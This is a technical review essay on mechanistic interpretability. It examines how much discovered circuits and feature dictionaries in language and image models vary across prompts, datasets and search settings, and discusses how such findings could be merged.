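Before teams merge circuits found on different sets of prompts, they need to know how much two circuits differ when the prompts stay the same. Four studies from 2026 measured how much circuits differ in language models and image classifiers. One changed the words in the prompts, another the phrasing, a third the examples in the dataset, and a fourth the search settings.

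### How a program finds a circuit

A language model such as GPT-2 consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Every component takes the outputs of earlier ones as input, so we can draw the model as a graph with an edge from each component to each later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges if we count a head's three kinds of input separately.

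A discovery program works with pairs of prompts, a clean one that contains the information needed for the behaviour and a corrupted one that lacks it. For "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", the corrupted version might replace the second "Tom" with a third name. To test an edge, the program runs the model on the clean prompt but sends the activation from the corrupted prompt along that edge.

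The program ACDC tests edges one at a time and permanently removes an edge if the model's predictions stay within a set distance of the full model's. If two routes through the network do the same job, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then keeps the other, because the predictions now depend on it. Small differences in the data can therefore decide which route ACDC keeps.

Attribution methods are faster because they estimate the effect of every edge at once. They multiply the change in each edge's activation by the rate at which the output responds, then keep the edges with the largest scores. Researchers can use zeros or averages instead of activations from a corrupted prompt. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

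Two common ways to compare circuits are overlap and transfer tests. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 33 percent. A transfer test runs a circuit found on one set of prompts on another set and measures how often it gives the right answer.

### Circuits for rare and common words

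In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the model's training data. A fifth condition mixes the bands in their natural proportions.

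The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of five conditions on five Pythia models, drawing new words each time. This gave 75 circuits.

| Model size (parameters) | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges common to all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 79.5% | 76.3% | 71% |
| 160 million | 58.9% | 55.7% | 67% |
| 410 million | 44.6% | 43.0% | 53% |
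| 1 billion | 47.8% | 46.5% | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5% | 36.6% | 14% |

The last column compares the common edges with a full circuit. Circuits from repeated searches on the same band differ in structure almost as much as circuits for different bands. A team that saw only one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily mistake this variation for evidence of two mechanisms.

Transfer tests suggest that the differences matter little, because edges that looked specific to one band helped almost as much in the other conditions. The researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for one band only. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random edges instead raised accuracy by 1 point.

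A looser core, made up of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99 percent of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The estimate for the smallest model was unstable because that model, even when complete, got only 30 to 67 percent of the prompts right.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they replaced the model's entire state at the final position. The swaps worked best in late layers, where that state may already contain the answer, as with the trivial model of addition.

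One real difference between the bands was where in the network the model's prediction settled. The researchers read off the provisional prediction after each layer and found that it settled 78 to 90 percent of the way through for rare words and 61 to 72 percent for common ones. So two teams could find interchangeable circuits and still disagree about the layer at which the answer appears.

### Could the test have found two mechanisms?

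A transfer test is useful only if it can fail, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small networks on prompts that begin with one of two cues. One cue means the network should copy a word from the prompt, and the other means it should ignore the prompt and give an answer from a memorised table.

Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not the table, and disabling MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers then ran the same search and comparison on those six:

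| Comparison | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits | 79% | 21% |
| Accuracy after transfer | nearly 100% | 58% |

The test scores each rule's answer against the other's, so guessing would be right half the time. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they use different components, at least in small networks built for the purpose. Two mechanisms that compete in a large pretrained model may be harder to separate.

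The test can also miss small advantages. To have an 80 percent chance of being detected, a circuit's advantage on its own band must be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The measured advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in all five models. It disappeared when the researchers replaced excluded activations with zeros, but the larger models then hardly worked. When they used averages instead of zeros, the advantage was no longer significant, although in the largest model the added edges still raised accuracy by 14 points on their own band and 9 on the others. A small degree of specialisation remains possible.

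ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at every position in the text at once. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, the two circuits would look identical.

A second task gave similar results. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, with a noun of the opposite number in between. Edges specific to one band helped 94 to 99 percent as much on other bands as on their own. Their advantage on their own band was significant only in the 410-million-parameter model, where it was 1.9 points. A core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions matched the full circuits' accuracy to within about 4 percent on average.

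### Resampled prompts and reworded prompts

Both tasks varied the words of the prompt but not its form. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separated the variation caused by drawing new prompts of the same form from the variation caused by changing the form.

Some of the variation between samples comes from the scoring method. The popular method EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, averages the output's response per unit of activation over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. This can misjudge an edge whose activation changes unevenly. Suppose the activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the output rises by 1/3, then 0, then 1/3. The true effect is 2/3. The responses are 1, 0 and 1, so EAP-IG multiplies their average, 2/3, by the total change, 5/3, and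 gets 10/9, which would rank this edge above one with a true effect of 1.

Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change in each step by the response in that step, which gives the correct 2/3. To test their method, called CEAP, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. In models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B, the circuits overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG. CEAP therefore improved repeatability, but its circuits were not consistently more faithful.

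The form of the prompt had a much larger effect. The researchers used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, drawn from many sentence templates, in which GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject. The prompts fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between groups. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M also used different circuits for different templates when identifying indirect objects.

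Part of this difference may come from the task, even though both versions can be called subject–verb agreement. In a prompt like "The book from the shops", the next verb must agree with "book", so the model has to use the number of an earlier noun rather than the most recent one. In a prompt like "The teachers the parent", the next verb must agree with the last word, "parent".

Transfer can fail badly between such prompts. Wu and colleagues describe two prompts whose circuits had an overlap of 13 percent. They measured the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones:

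| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

On the second prompt, the borrowed circuit favoured the wrong verb. This is a single pair, chosen to show that such reversals happen, so it is not evidence of how common they are.

Wu and colleagues tested whether having fewer connections forces a network to use one circuit for all templates, using models trained to write code with most of their weights set to zero. On a task about closing quotation marks, the average overlap between templates was 37 percent in an ordinary model and 31 percent in a sparse model of similar quality. On a task about "else" and "elif", it was 39 percent in both. Removing more weights raised the overlap between templates, but it also raised the overlap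 between different tasks, so the circuits may have overlapped more just because the model had fewer components to use.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Their measurements support a weaker claim, since the team did not systematically test whether circuits transfer between templates, and the copying experiments show that circuits with little overlap can transfer well. However, the near-zero overlap between the two groups is unlikely to be noise, because circuits within each group were similar.

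### Guarantees when the dataset changes slightly

Researchers can also make the search itself more stable. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) repeats the search on many random subsets of the data. The main image experiments use 1,000 subsets, each made by dropping each example with probability p = 0.6. The certified circuit includes a component if more than 95% of the searches select it (τ = 0.95). If more than 95% reject it, the method rules it out. The remaining components are left undecided, and the circuit excludes them too.

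This voting supports a guarantee. Suppose somebody adds, removes or replaces r examples. With probability pʳ, a random subset leaves out all the affected examples, and the change then makes no difference. The share of searches that select a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. It stays at or above one half if

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2.

For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the left side is 0.55 when r = 1 and 0.31 when r = 2, so the guarantee covers one changed example. With p = 0.99, it would cover 59, the largest number the paper reports, but each search would use only about 1 percent of the data.

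Anani and colleagues state the guarantee as an unchanged verdict, but their argument shows only that a component keeps its majority. For example, if the search always selects an edge unless one particular image is present, adding that image lowers the edge's share from 100 to 60 percent, and a new run of the method would give no verdict on the edge. The guarantee is still useful for merging, because if two teams' datasets differ by at most r examples, one team's certified circuit cannot contain a component that the other has ruled out.

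Certified circuits were also smaller. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a certified circuit answered every test prompt correctly with 13 percent of the model's edges, while the ordinary method needed 30 percent. On a harder version of the task with changed prompts, the best certified circuit reached 91 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for the best ordinary one.

On a set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuits 94 percent. These figures don't show that the circuits recognise objects better than the network does, because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit for crocodiles could score 100 percent on that test by answering "crocodile" to everything.

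The guarantee covers small edits to one dataset. Two teams that use different sentence templates may have no prompts in common, and the guarantee does not cover a difference that large. When Anani and colleagues repeated the search on new sets of images, certified circuits usually overlapped more than ordinary ones, but this is a measured result that the guarantee does not cover.

### Circuits found with different settings

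In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who made different but defensible choices would reach the same conclusion about one model. Using GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, Mahale varied seven choices, including the scoring method, the replacement activations, the measure of faithfulness, the size threshold and the prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. For the others, no circuit met their threshold.

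A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and on few or many components. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, with 41 percent of the total, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next, with 28 percent, attributed it mainly to late layers.

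The median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent. It was this low in large part because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. Even if the larger circuit contains the smaller, a circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.1 percent, and about 18 percent of all pairs were of this kind.

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27 percent of pairs, against 42 percent for random circuits of the same sizes. Discovered circuits therefore carry information about the model, but their advantage comes from small circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, statements from discovered circuits differed in 43 to 57 percent of pairs, and those from random circuits in at most 14 percent. A random circuit of that size touches nearly every component, so it almost always produces the same statement.

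Mahale also checked whether pairs of circuits were right on the same prompts, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two circuits would both be right or both be wrong if their errors were unrelated. If each is right on 90 percent of prompts, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. Kappa is then 0 if they agree on exactly 82 percent of prompts, and 1 if they fail on the same prompts. The circuits in the study agreed on 60 percent of prompts, but kappa was only 0.0146, so one circuit's failures gave almost no information about where another would fail.

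### Whether the circuits are interchangeable

Mahale presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues. If searches merely picked different versions of one mechanism, their circuits should behave alike, but their behavior agrees only about as often as chance would predict (kappa near zero). But the two studies differ in so many respects that both sets of measurements can be right.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
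|---|---|---|
| Models | five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Tasks | copying, subject–verb agreement | indirect object identification |
| What varied | mainly word frequency | mainly the settings of the search |
| Circuit size | one threshold for each model and task | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Main test | average accuracy on other prompts | success on the same prompts |

Many of Mahale's circuits hardly performed the task. A third of them had only 10 edges. Accuracy ranged from 51 percent for the smallest circuits, about what guessing between the two names would give, to 95 percent for the largest. Two circuits with chance accuracy will succeed on different prompts whether the model has one mechanism or several. In the copying experiments, all the circuits from the four larger models kept at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy on their own band.

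Size is not the full explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large, accurate circuits. But the copying circuits may also have a low kappa. In models above 70 million parameters, pairs of them agreed on 78 to 93 percent of prompts, and their average accuracy was between 88 and 96 percent, depending on the model. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect agreement of 0.88² + 0.12² = 79 percent at the lowest accuracy and 0.96² + 0.04² = 92 percent at the highest. The reported agreement is close to these values, so it does not show that the circuits fail on the same prompts.

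Low kappa also matters less when circuits are accurate. If two circuits are each right on 95 percent of prompts, both are right on at least 90 percent, whatever their kappa. Some of the remaining errors may come from the activations that replace the excluded edges rather than from the mechanism under study. The circuits in the copying task are interchangeable if we care about average accuracy, but perhaps not if we need to predict individual failures.

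In Mahale's data, holding the measure of faithfulness constant lowered the rate of differing statements from 73 to 59 percent. Holding the type of prompt constant lowered it by less than 1 percentage point, and using the same sample of prompts lowered it by only 0.1 points. These broad statements therefore depended much more on the method than on the inputs. Two teams that want to merge circuits should agree on a method and a circuit size before they attribute any difference to their prompts.

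A direct comparison would measure kappa for accurate circuits of equal size, varying only the prompts first and then only the method. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, one of the models from the copying experiments.

### Building one circuit from several

Three simple ways to merge circuits are to keep the edges found in all of them, in most of them, or in at least one. Keeping only the edges found in all of them often fails. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions preserved only 14 percent of a full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three conditions preserved nearly all of it.

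Alternative routes can explain the gap. Suppose a network can pass a signal along route p or route q, and two of three searches keep p while the third keeps q. The edges common to all three searches include neither route, so the signal is lost. A majority vote keeps p, which restores the signal. If there were a third route r and the searches kept p, q and r respectively, a majority vote would keep none of them, and only the union would carry the signal.

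This failure is easy to miss with a lenient test. Many researchers test a circuit with all the outgoing edges of its components, including those that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the largest model's strict core by 85 percentage points. The extra edges supplied the missing routes, which made the incomplete merged circuit seem almost complete.

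Combining repeated searches on the same band raised accuracy by about 5 points but hardly changed how well the circuits transferred. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were right on 92 percent of prompts with common words, while circuits for common words were right on only 72 percent of prompts with rarer words. The rarer-word circuits were larger and contained more of what the common-word circuits needed. This pattern did not hold for subject–verb agreement, so choosing the circuit from the rarer words is not a general rule.

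Majority votes are riskier when the network uses different mechanisms for different prompts. If it uses one circuit on seven templates and another, with no edges in common, on three, a majority vote keeps only the first circuit. A union would keep both. Wu and colleagues did not report testing such unions across their two groups of templates.

The evidence on unions of circuits comes mainly from image models. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) found circuits for individual classes of object in vision transformers. The union of two classes' circuits could tell the classes apart without further training. This merges circuits for two different answers rather than two accounts of one behaviour.

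When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for one class with different images, the circuits overlapped by 60 to 80 percent and shared a core. They suggest reporting a distribution over plausible circuits instead of a single circuit. The distribution would show which edges are nearly always necessary and which substitute for one another, a distinction that a single merged list would lose.

Taking the union of circuits can also reduce accuracy by adding components. In the image experiments by Anani and colleagues, accuracy rose as circuits grew, then fell because the additional components supported competing answers. Even a merged circuit that performs well can mix two mechanisms, as the circuit for two tasks did in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

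### Conflicts among three or more circuits

An overlap measurement compares two circuits at a time, and a transfer test evaluates one circuit on one set of prompts. Neither can reveal a conflict that appears only when three or more circuits are combined.

Suppose three teams find circuits that share a core, which pushes toward the right answer with strength 2.5. Each circuit also has one edge of its own that pushes the other way with strength 1, and the answer is right if the total is positive. Each circuit alone totals 1.5 and the union of any two totals 0.5, so each circuit and each merged pair gives the right answer. The union of all three totals 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and gives the wrong answer. The full network can still be right if its other edges add more than 0.5 toward the right answer. Researchers have to run the union of all three circuits to find such a conflict.

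The experiment closest to a test of this kind used the core, meaning the parts found in at least three of the five conditions. This core draws on all five circuits and worked on prompts from every band, which is good evidence for a merged circuit on these two tasks, where only the words change. None of the four studies reports a similar test across sentence templates, where the circuits differ most.

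A merged circuit is only a list of edges. Even if it performed perfectly on every test, three teams' findings about which of its attention heads attend to the same name could contradict one another, as in the three-region example. The three-claim test could reveal this, but it requires knowing how often each pair of heads attends to the same name, and none of the four studies reports these frequencies.

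## Measurements of features across datasets and contexts

Researchers find different circuits when they use different prompts, and different features when they use different datasets. Two teams may describe the same neuron differently or find different directions for the same concept. To merge their findings, they need to know how the features found in one region of the inputs translate into those found in another.

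### Neurons and concept vectors on different datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the 768 neurons in the final layer of the language model BERT. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

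Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both saw a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, and in only 14 percent of randomly drawn sets. But they also saw one in 82 percent of the sets that most activated a random direction in activation space. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

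The illusion arises because each dataset occupies its own part of activation space, where nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from one neighbourhood, so they resemble one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish global concept directions, which represent a concept in any text, from dataset-level ones, which do so only in text like the dataset's.

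One test was whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activity rises. This was true of 27 percent of word–neuron pairs in the novels and 23 percent in the Wikipedia passages. The trend was the same in both datasets for 5.9 percent of pairs, compared with about 3.1 percent expected if the datasets were unrelated. Some trends are therefore global, but most of those in one dataset do not appear in the other.

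Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar problem in a network that classifies scenes. A concept vector is a direction that separates the network's activations on images containing a concept from those on other images. For each of 32 concepts, they computed one vector from the ADE20k image collection and another from Pascal. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078 according to the paper's text, or 0.087 according to a table.

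The two vectors could detect the same thing despite their low similarity. If two neurons are always equally active on a collection of images, vectors along the two neurons classify those images identically, even though the vectors are at right angles. Testing each vector on the other collection would show whether the vectors agree. The difference in neuron labels is harder to dismiss. Of 123 neurons that Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled with both collections, 60 got very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

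### Feature dictionaries from different texts

Most recent work on features uses sparse autoencoders, each of which learns a list of directions called a dictionary. Researchers compare two dictionaries by counting how many directions in one have a close match in the other.

Feature dictionaries differ even when they are trained on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. When dictionaries trained on different texts disagree, the difference in texts may therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

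The reproducibility of features also depends on the length of training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that the overlap between dictionaries with different starting weights rose during training and reached 20 percent after 200 million activations, counting only matches with a cosine above 0.9. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features keep becoming more reproducible after a dictionary has been trained on enough data to reconstruct activations well.

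In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions in a dictionary from one collection had a one-to-one match in a dictionary from another, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The match rate for principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, was at most 15 percent and usually about 1 percent. One collection contains the other four, so the highest figures may partly reflect shared text.

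Their theory is that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" directions from one very long list. A dictionary with room for m directions recovers an atom if

p ≥ C × T(m),

where p is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, C is a constant and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. Dictionaries from two datasets should then share the atoms that are common in both. If the theory is right, regional dictionaries are excerpts from one global list, and researchers could merge them by combining their atoms.

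The measurements partly support this, since directions that are common in both datasets were more likely to have a match. But the theory doesn't explain most of the overlap that Peng and colleagues measured. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls in proportion to 1/i², the theorem guarantees an overlap on the order of √16,384 = 128 atoms, while the lowest measured overlap is about 4,300 directions. The experiments also cover only embedding models.

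The dataset can also change the features a dictionary learns. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), a dictionary trained on artificial data with known features mixed correlated features together. It added some of one feature to another when the two were positively correlated, and subtracted some when they were negatively correlated. For example, a dictionary trained on one dataset might learn "question" plus 0.3 times "French", and a dictionary trained on another might learn "question" minus 0.3 times "French". If the "question" and "French" directions are at right angles, the cosine between the two learned features is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83, which counts as a match at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

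*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. For example, no feature should be active only when another one is. Real dictionaries met the conditions on their own training data but increasingly failed them on datasets less like it, so a dictionary, like a circuit, holds only over some region of data. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by training without an external dataset.

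Three dictionaries that overlap in pairs may have no directions common to all three. If 59 percent of one dictionary's directions match a second dictionary and 59 percent match a third, at least 18 percent match both. If both figures are 26 percent, there may be no directions that match both. Matching is also not transitive. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, matching directions can be about 45 degrees apart, so one direction can match a second, and the second a third, while the first and third are at right angles.

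### A direction that reverses during a conversation

A direction can even change its meaning within one text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a linear classifier to tell true from false answers to general yes/no questions. Let φ be the classifier's score for an answer. They summarised how well the direction worked by the margin

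sum over questions of φ(true answer) − φ(false answer).

A negative margin means the direction has reversed. When the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers, the margin became negative even for general questions, so the direction might have represented the expected answer instead of the true one. To rule this out, they added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the classifier had to find a direction that worked in both settings.

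They then replayed conversations in which a model discusses its own consciousness or claims to be a god. The new direction still worked for general questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth with the role. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. They tested few conversations, and representations changed little in the smallest Gemma model they tried, which has 4 billion parameters. Even so, they found that a direction could represent factuality in one context but not in another within the same model.

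Researchers can merge two accounts that differ by a reversed sign if they record the reversal. In these conversations, recording one sign per context is not enough, because general questions keep the original sign. The data region has to specify both the topic of the question and the conversation before it.

### Merging up to translation

Suppose each region has its own list of features, and a map g(i→j) translates the values in region i's list into those in region j's. The regions have one global list if there is a reversible map Uᵢ from each region's list to the global one such that

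Uᵢ = Uⱼ g(i→j)

for all neighbouring regions. Translating straight to the global list must give the same result as going through a neighbour.

This forces the maps around every loop to cancel. For three regions, applying the maps from right to left gives

g(3→1) g(2→3) g(1→2) = U₁⁻¹U₃ × U₃⁻¹U₂ × U₂⁻¹U₁ = I,

where I is the map that changes nothing. Conversely, if every loop cancels, we can use one region's list as the global list and translate the others into it along any path. All the paths give the same result. The loop mismatch is whatever remains when a loop does not cancel, as with the loop of odds that multiplied to 8.

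Suppose three teams study letters, reports and reviews, and each finds one direction for how formal a text is. Each team chooses which end of its direction to call positive.

| Translation | Map |
|---|---|
| letters to reports | × 1 |
| reports to reviews | × 1 |
| reviews to letters | × −1 |

Any two teams can merge their lists by reversing one team's sign if necessary, but all three teams cannot, because a value of 1 for letters becomes −1 after going around the loop. Reversing the sign in one region changes two of the maps, so the number of −1s stays odd and never reaches zero. If there were two −1s, reversing the sign in the region those two maps share would remove both.

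This can happen when a direction turns gradually from region to region. For example, the directions for letters, reports and reviews might lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The directions for letters and reports are 60 degrees apart, as are those for reports and reviews, so the values in each pair usually rise together. The directions for letters and reviews are 120 degrees apart, so the best match between them requires reversing the sign of one.

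A loop mismatch rules out a single formality feature for all the regions, but a global account with more features is still possible, because two coordinates are enough to describe all three directions in this plane. As with the odds, the mismatch can't occur if the maps are exact and some text with a nonzero value lies in all three regions.

### Loop mismatch in Llama 3.2

In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia measures loop mismatch in Llama 3.2 3B. The method has five steps:

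1. Record about 200,000 activations at layer 16 on encyclopedia articles, web pages and code. Each activation is a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. Group similar activations into 128 clusters, which serve as the regions, and link each cluster to its nearest neighbours.
3. In each cluster, find the 32 perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and use them as local coordinates.
4. For each link from u to v, take the boundary points, whose two nearest cluster centres are those of u and v. Fit a linear map from u's coordinates to v's on these points, then replace it with the nearest rotation or reflection, Q.
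5. Compute a reference map P by aligning the two sets of directions without using the boundary points, and compare the two maps with g = PᵀQ. (Pᵀ reverses P.)

If the boundary points imply the same translation as the reference map, g changes nothing. Each activation has only one pair of nearest centres, so it contributes to fitting at most one link. The maps around a loop are therefore fitted to different activations, and no shared points force them to cancel out.

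The largest connected group had 90 clusters and 173 usable links. To avoid checking every possible loop, Javidnia uses a spanning tree, a set of 89 links that connects all 90 clusters without forming a loop. One can always choose coordinates in which the maps along the tree change nothing. Each of the other 84 links closes exactly one loop with the tree, and in these coordinates the map on that link is the loop's mismatch. In the formality example, the tree could link letters to reports and reports to reviews, which would leave −1 on the link from reviews to letters.

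If all 84 loops cancel, every other loop does too. The computed mismatches agreed with this theorem to within rounding error, which confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about the model. A different tree would give different loops, so the average mismatch depends on which tree is used.

For a loop whose maps multiply to h, the score is

D = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k),

where k = 32 and ‖h − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The mean was 0.554. If h turned every direction by the same angle, this score would correspond to about 46 degrees.

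Some of the mismatch may come from poorly determined maps. A fitted map can shrink a direction almost to nothing, but Q restores its full length, so noise in that direction counts as much as a clear relation in another. Javidnia therefore repeated the computation without the links whose maps shrink some direction below a given fraction of its length:

| Smallest fraction allowed | Links | Loops | Mean mismatch | Largest mismatch |
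|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 173 | 84 | 0.554 | 0.842 |
| 0.01 | 129 | 46 | 0.517 | 0.799 |
| 0.015 | 90 | 29 | 0.508 | 0.799 |
| 0.02 | 75 | 17 | 0.456 | 0.789 |

The decline suggests that unreliable links inflate the score, but each row averages over a different set of loops. Even the strictest filter keeps maps that shrink a direction to 2 percent of its length, so it may leave much of the noise.

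As a control, Javidnia replaced the 32 directions in every cluster with random ones. The mean score rose to 1.002 and the maximum to 1.045, about what we would expect by chance, since a random rotation in 32 dimensions typically scores close to 1. The real clusters clearly have more structure than random directions. However, the control doesn't show how large the score would be if a global list existed and the maps contained only estimation errors. Regions drawn at random from the same activations would be a better comparison.

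The score was fairly stable when other settings changed, staying between 0.537 and 0.576 with 64 to 256 clusters and 16 or 32 dimensions. With the original settings, the score was 0.546 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.690 for Qwen 2.5 3B. Within Llama, it ranged from 0.430 at layer 12 to 0.668 at layer 4.

### Problems with the score

Javidnia acknowledges that the mismatch is relative to the reference map. This is a serious limitation, because the score can be 0 even when the translations themselves do not cancel. In the formality example, if the boundary points are spread evenly in all directions, the fitted maps and the reference maps are both 1, 1 and −1. They agree on every link, so g is 1 throughout and the score is 0, even though going around the loop still reverses a value's sign.

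The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The map Q goes from u to v and Pᵀ goes back, so g starts and ends in u's coordinates. The next g in the loop starts and ends in v's. Multiplying the two maps treats the first coordinate in u as the first coordinate in v, even if the two directions are unrelated.

For example, suppose three regions have two coordinates each. Let g be a turn of 45 degrees from region 1 to region 2, −45 degrees from region 2 to region 3, and 0 degrees from region 3 to region 1. The turns cancel, so the score is 0. Now reverse the sign of one coordinate in region 2, which changes nothing about the network. The −45 degree turn becomes 45 degrees because it takes place in region 2's coordinates, and the other two turns stay the same. The total is now 90 degrees and the score is 1.

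The paper argues that the score does not depend on coordinates, but that argument requires maps from one region to the next, and g is not such a map. Principal component analysis does not determine the sign of each direction, so software sets it by convention. Repeating the analysis with the same convention can give stable results without revealing the problem. Multiplying the fitted maps Q around each loop would avoid both this problem and the dependence on P.

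The paper gives the range of D as 0 to 1, but a complete sign reversal scores √2, about 1.41, and the random control also exceeds 1. A related score measures disagreement between Q and P on single links. One table gives its maximum as 0.374, while another reports about 0.70 for a link in the same graph, so the two tables appear to use different scales. This does not affect the loop scores, because D uses its own scale.

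The 32 directions in each cluster are those with the most variation. Nobody has shown that they represent concepts, so even a correct measurement on them would not show that a feature such as "French" changes its meaning around a loop.

### Loops through neighbouring images

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, measure loops in the input space of image classifiers. They start with one image, vary it along a small circle of 12 points and return to the start. At each step, they find the rotation that best aligns the activations around one point with those around the next. They then multiply the rotations to get H and divide ‖H − I‖ by 2√p, where p is the number of activations in the layer. This score lies between 0 and 1. On the same scale, Llama's mean of 0.554 would be 0.39.

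In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the first hidden layer scored only 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. The appendix reports 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ for a control network with its nonlinear steps removed, and 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ for loops that stay very close to the starting image. Both controls should score 0, so the first layer's score is close to the level of numerical error.

This is because, at each step, the published algorithm selects one set of activations near the midpoint and aligns it with itself. The best rotation is then no rotation, so in exact arithmetic every loop cancels in any network. The paper uses this argument to prove that linear layers score 0, but the argument doesn't depend on linearity.

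When Sevetlidis and Pavlidis chose separate neighbours for the two points, the score jumped to 0.222. They treat this as an error caused by mismatched neighbours, which is plausible because the method then pairs activations from different images. Neither version reliably measures how much features turn around the loop.

They also report that a network with irregular responses to shifted images scored 3 × 10⁻⁴, against 8 × 10⁻⁷ for one with regular responses. This difference may also come from the software. If the activations don't vary along some direction, many rotations align them equally well, and the program may return an arbitrary one.

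Feature dictionaries would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train separate dictionaries on French text, English text and code, then match each French feature to its closest English feature, that feature to its closest code feature, and that one to its closest French feature. The share of French features for which this chain ends at the starting feature, with the same sign, would show how many could belong to a common list. Repeating the test with three dictionaries trained on the same text from different starting weights would show how many chains fail to return for reasons unrelated to the data.
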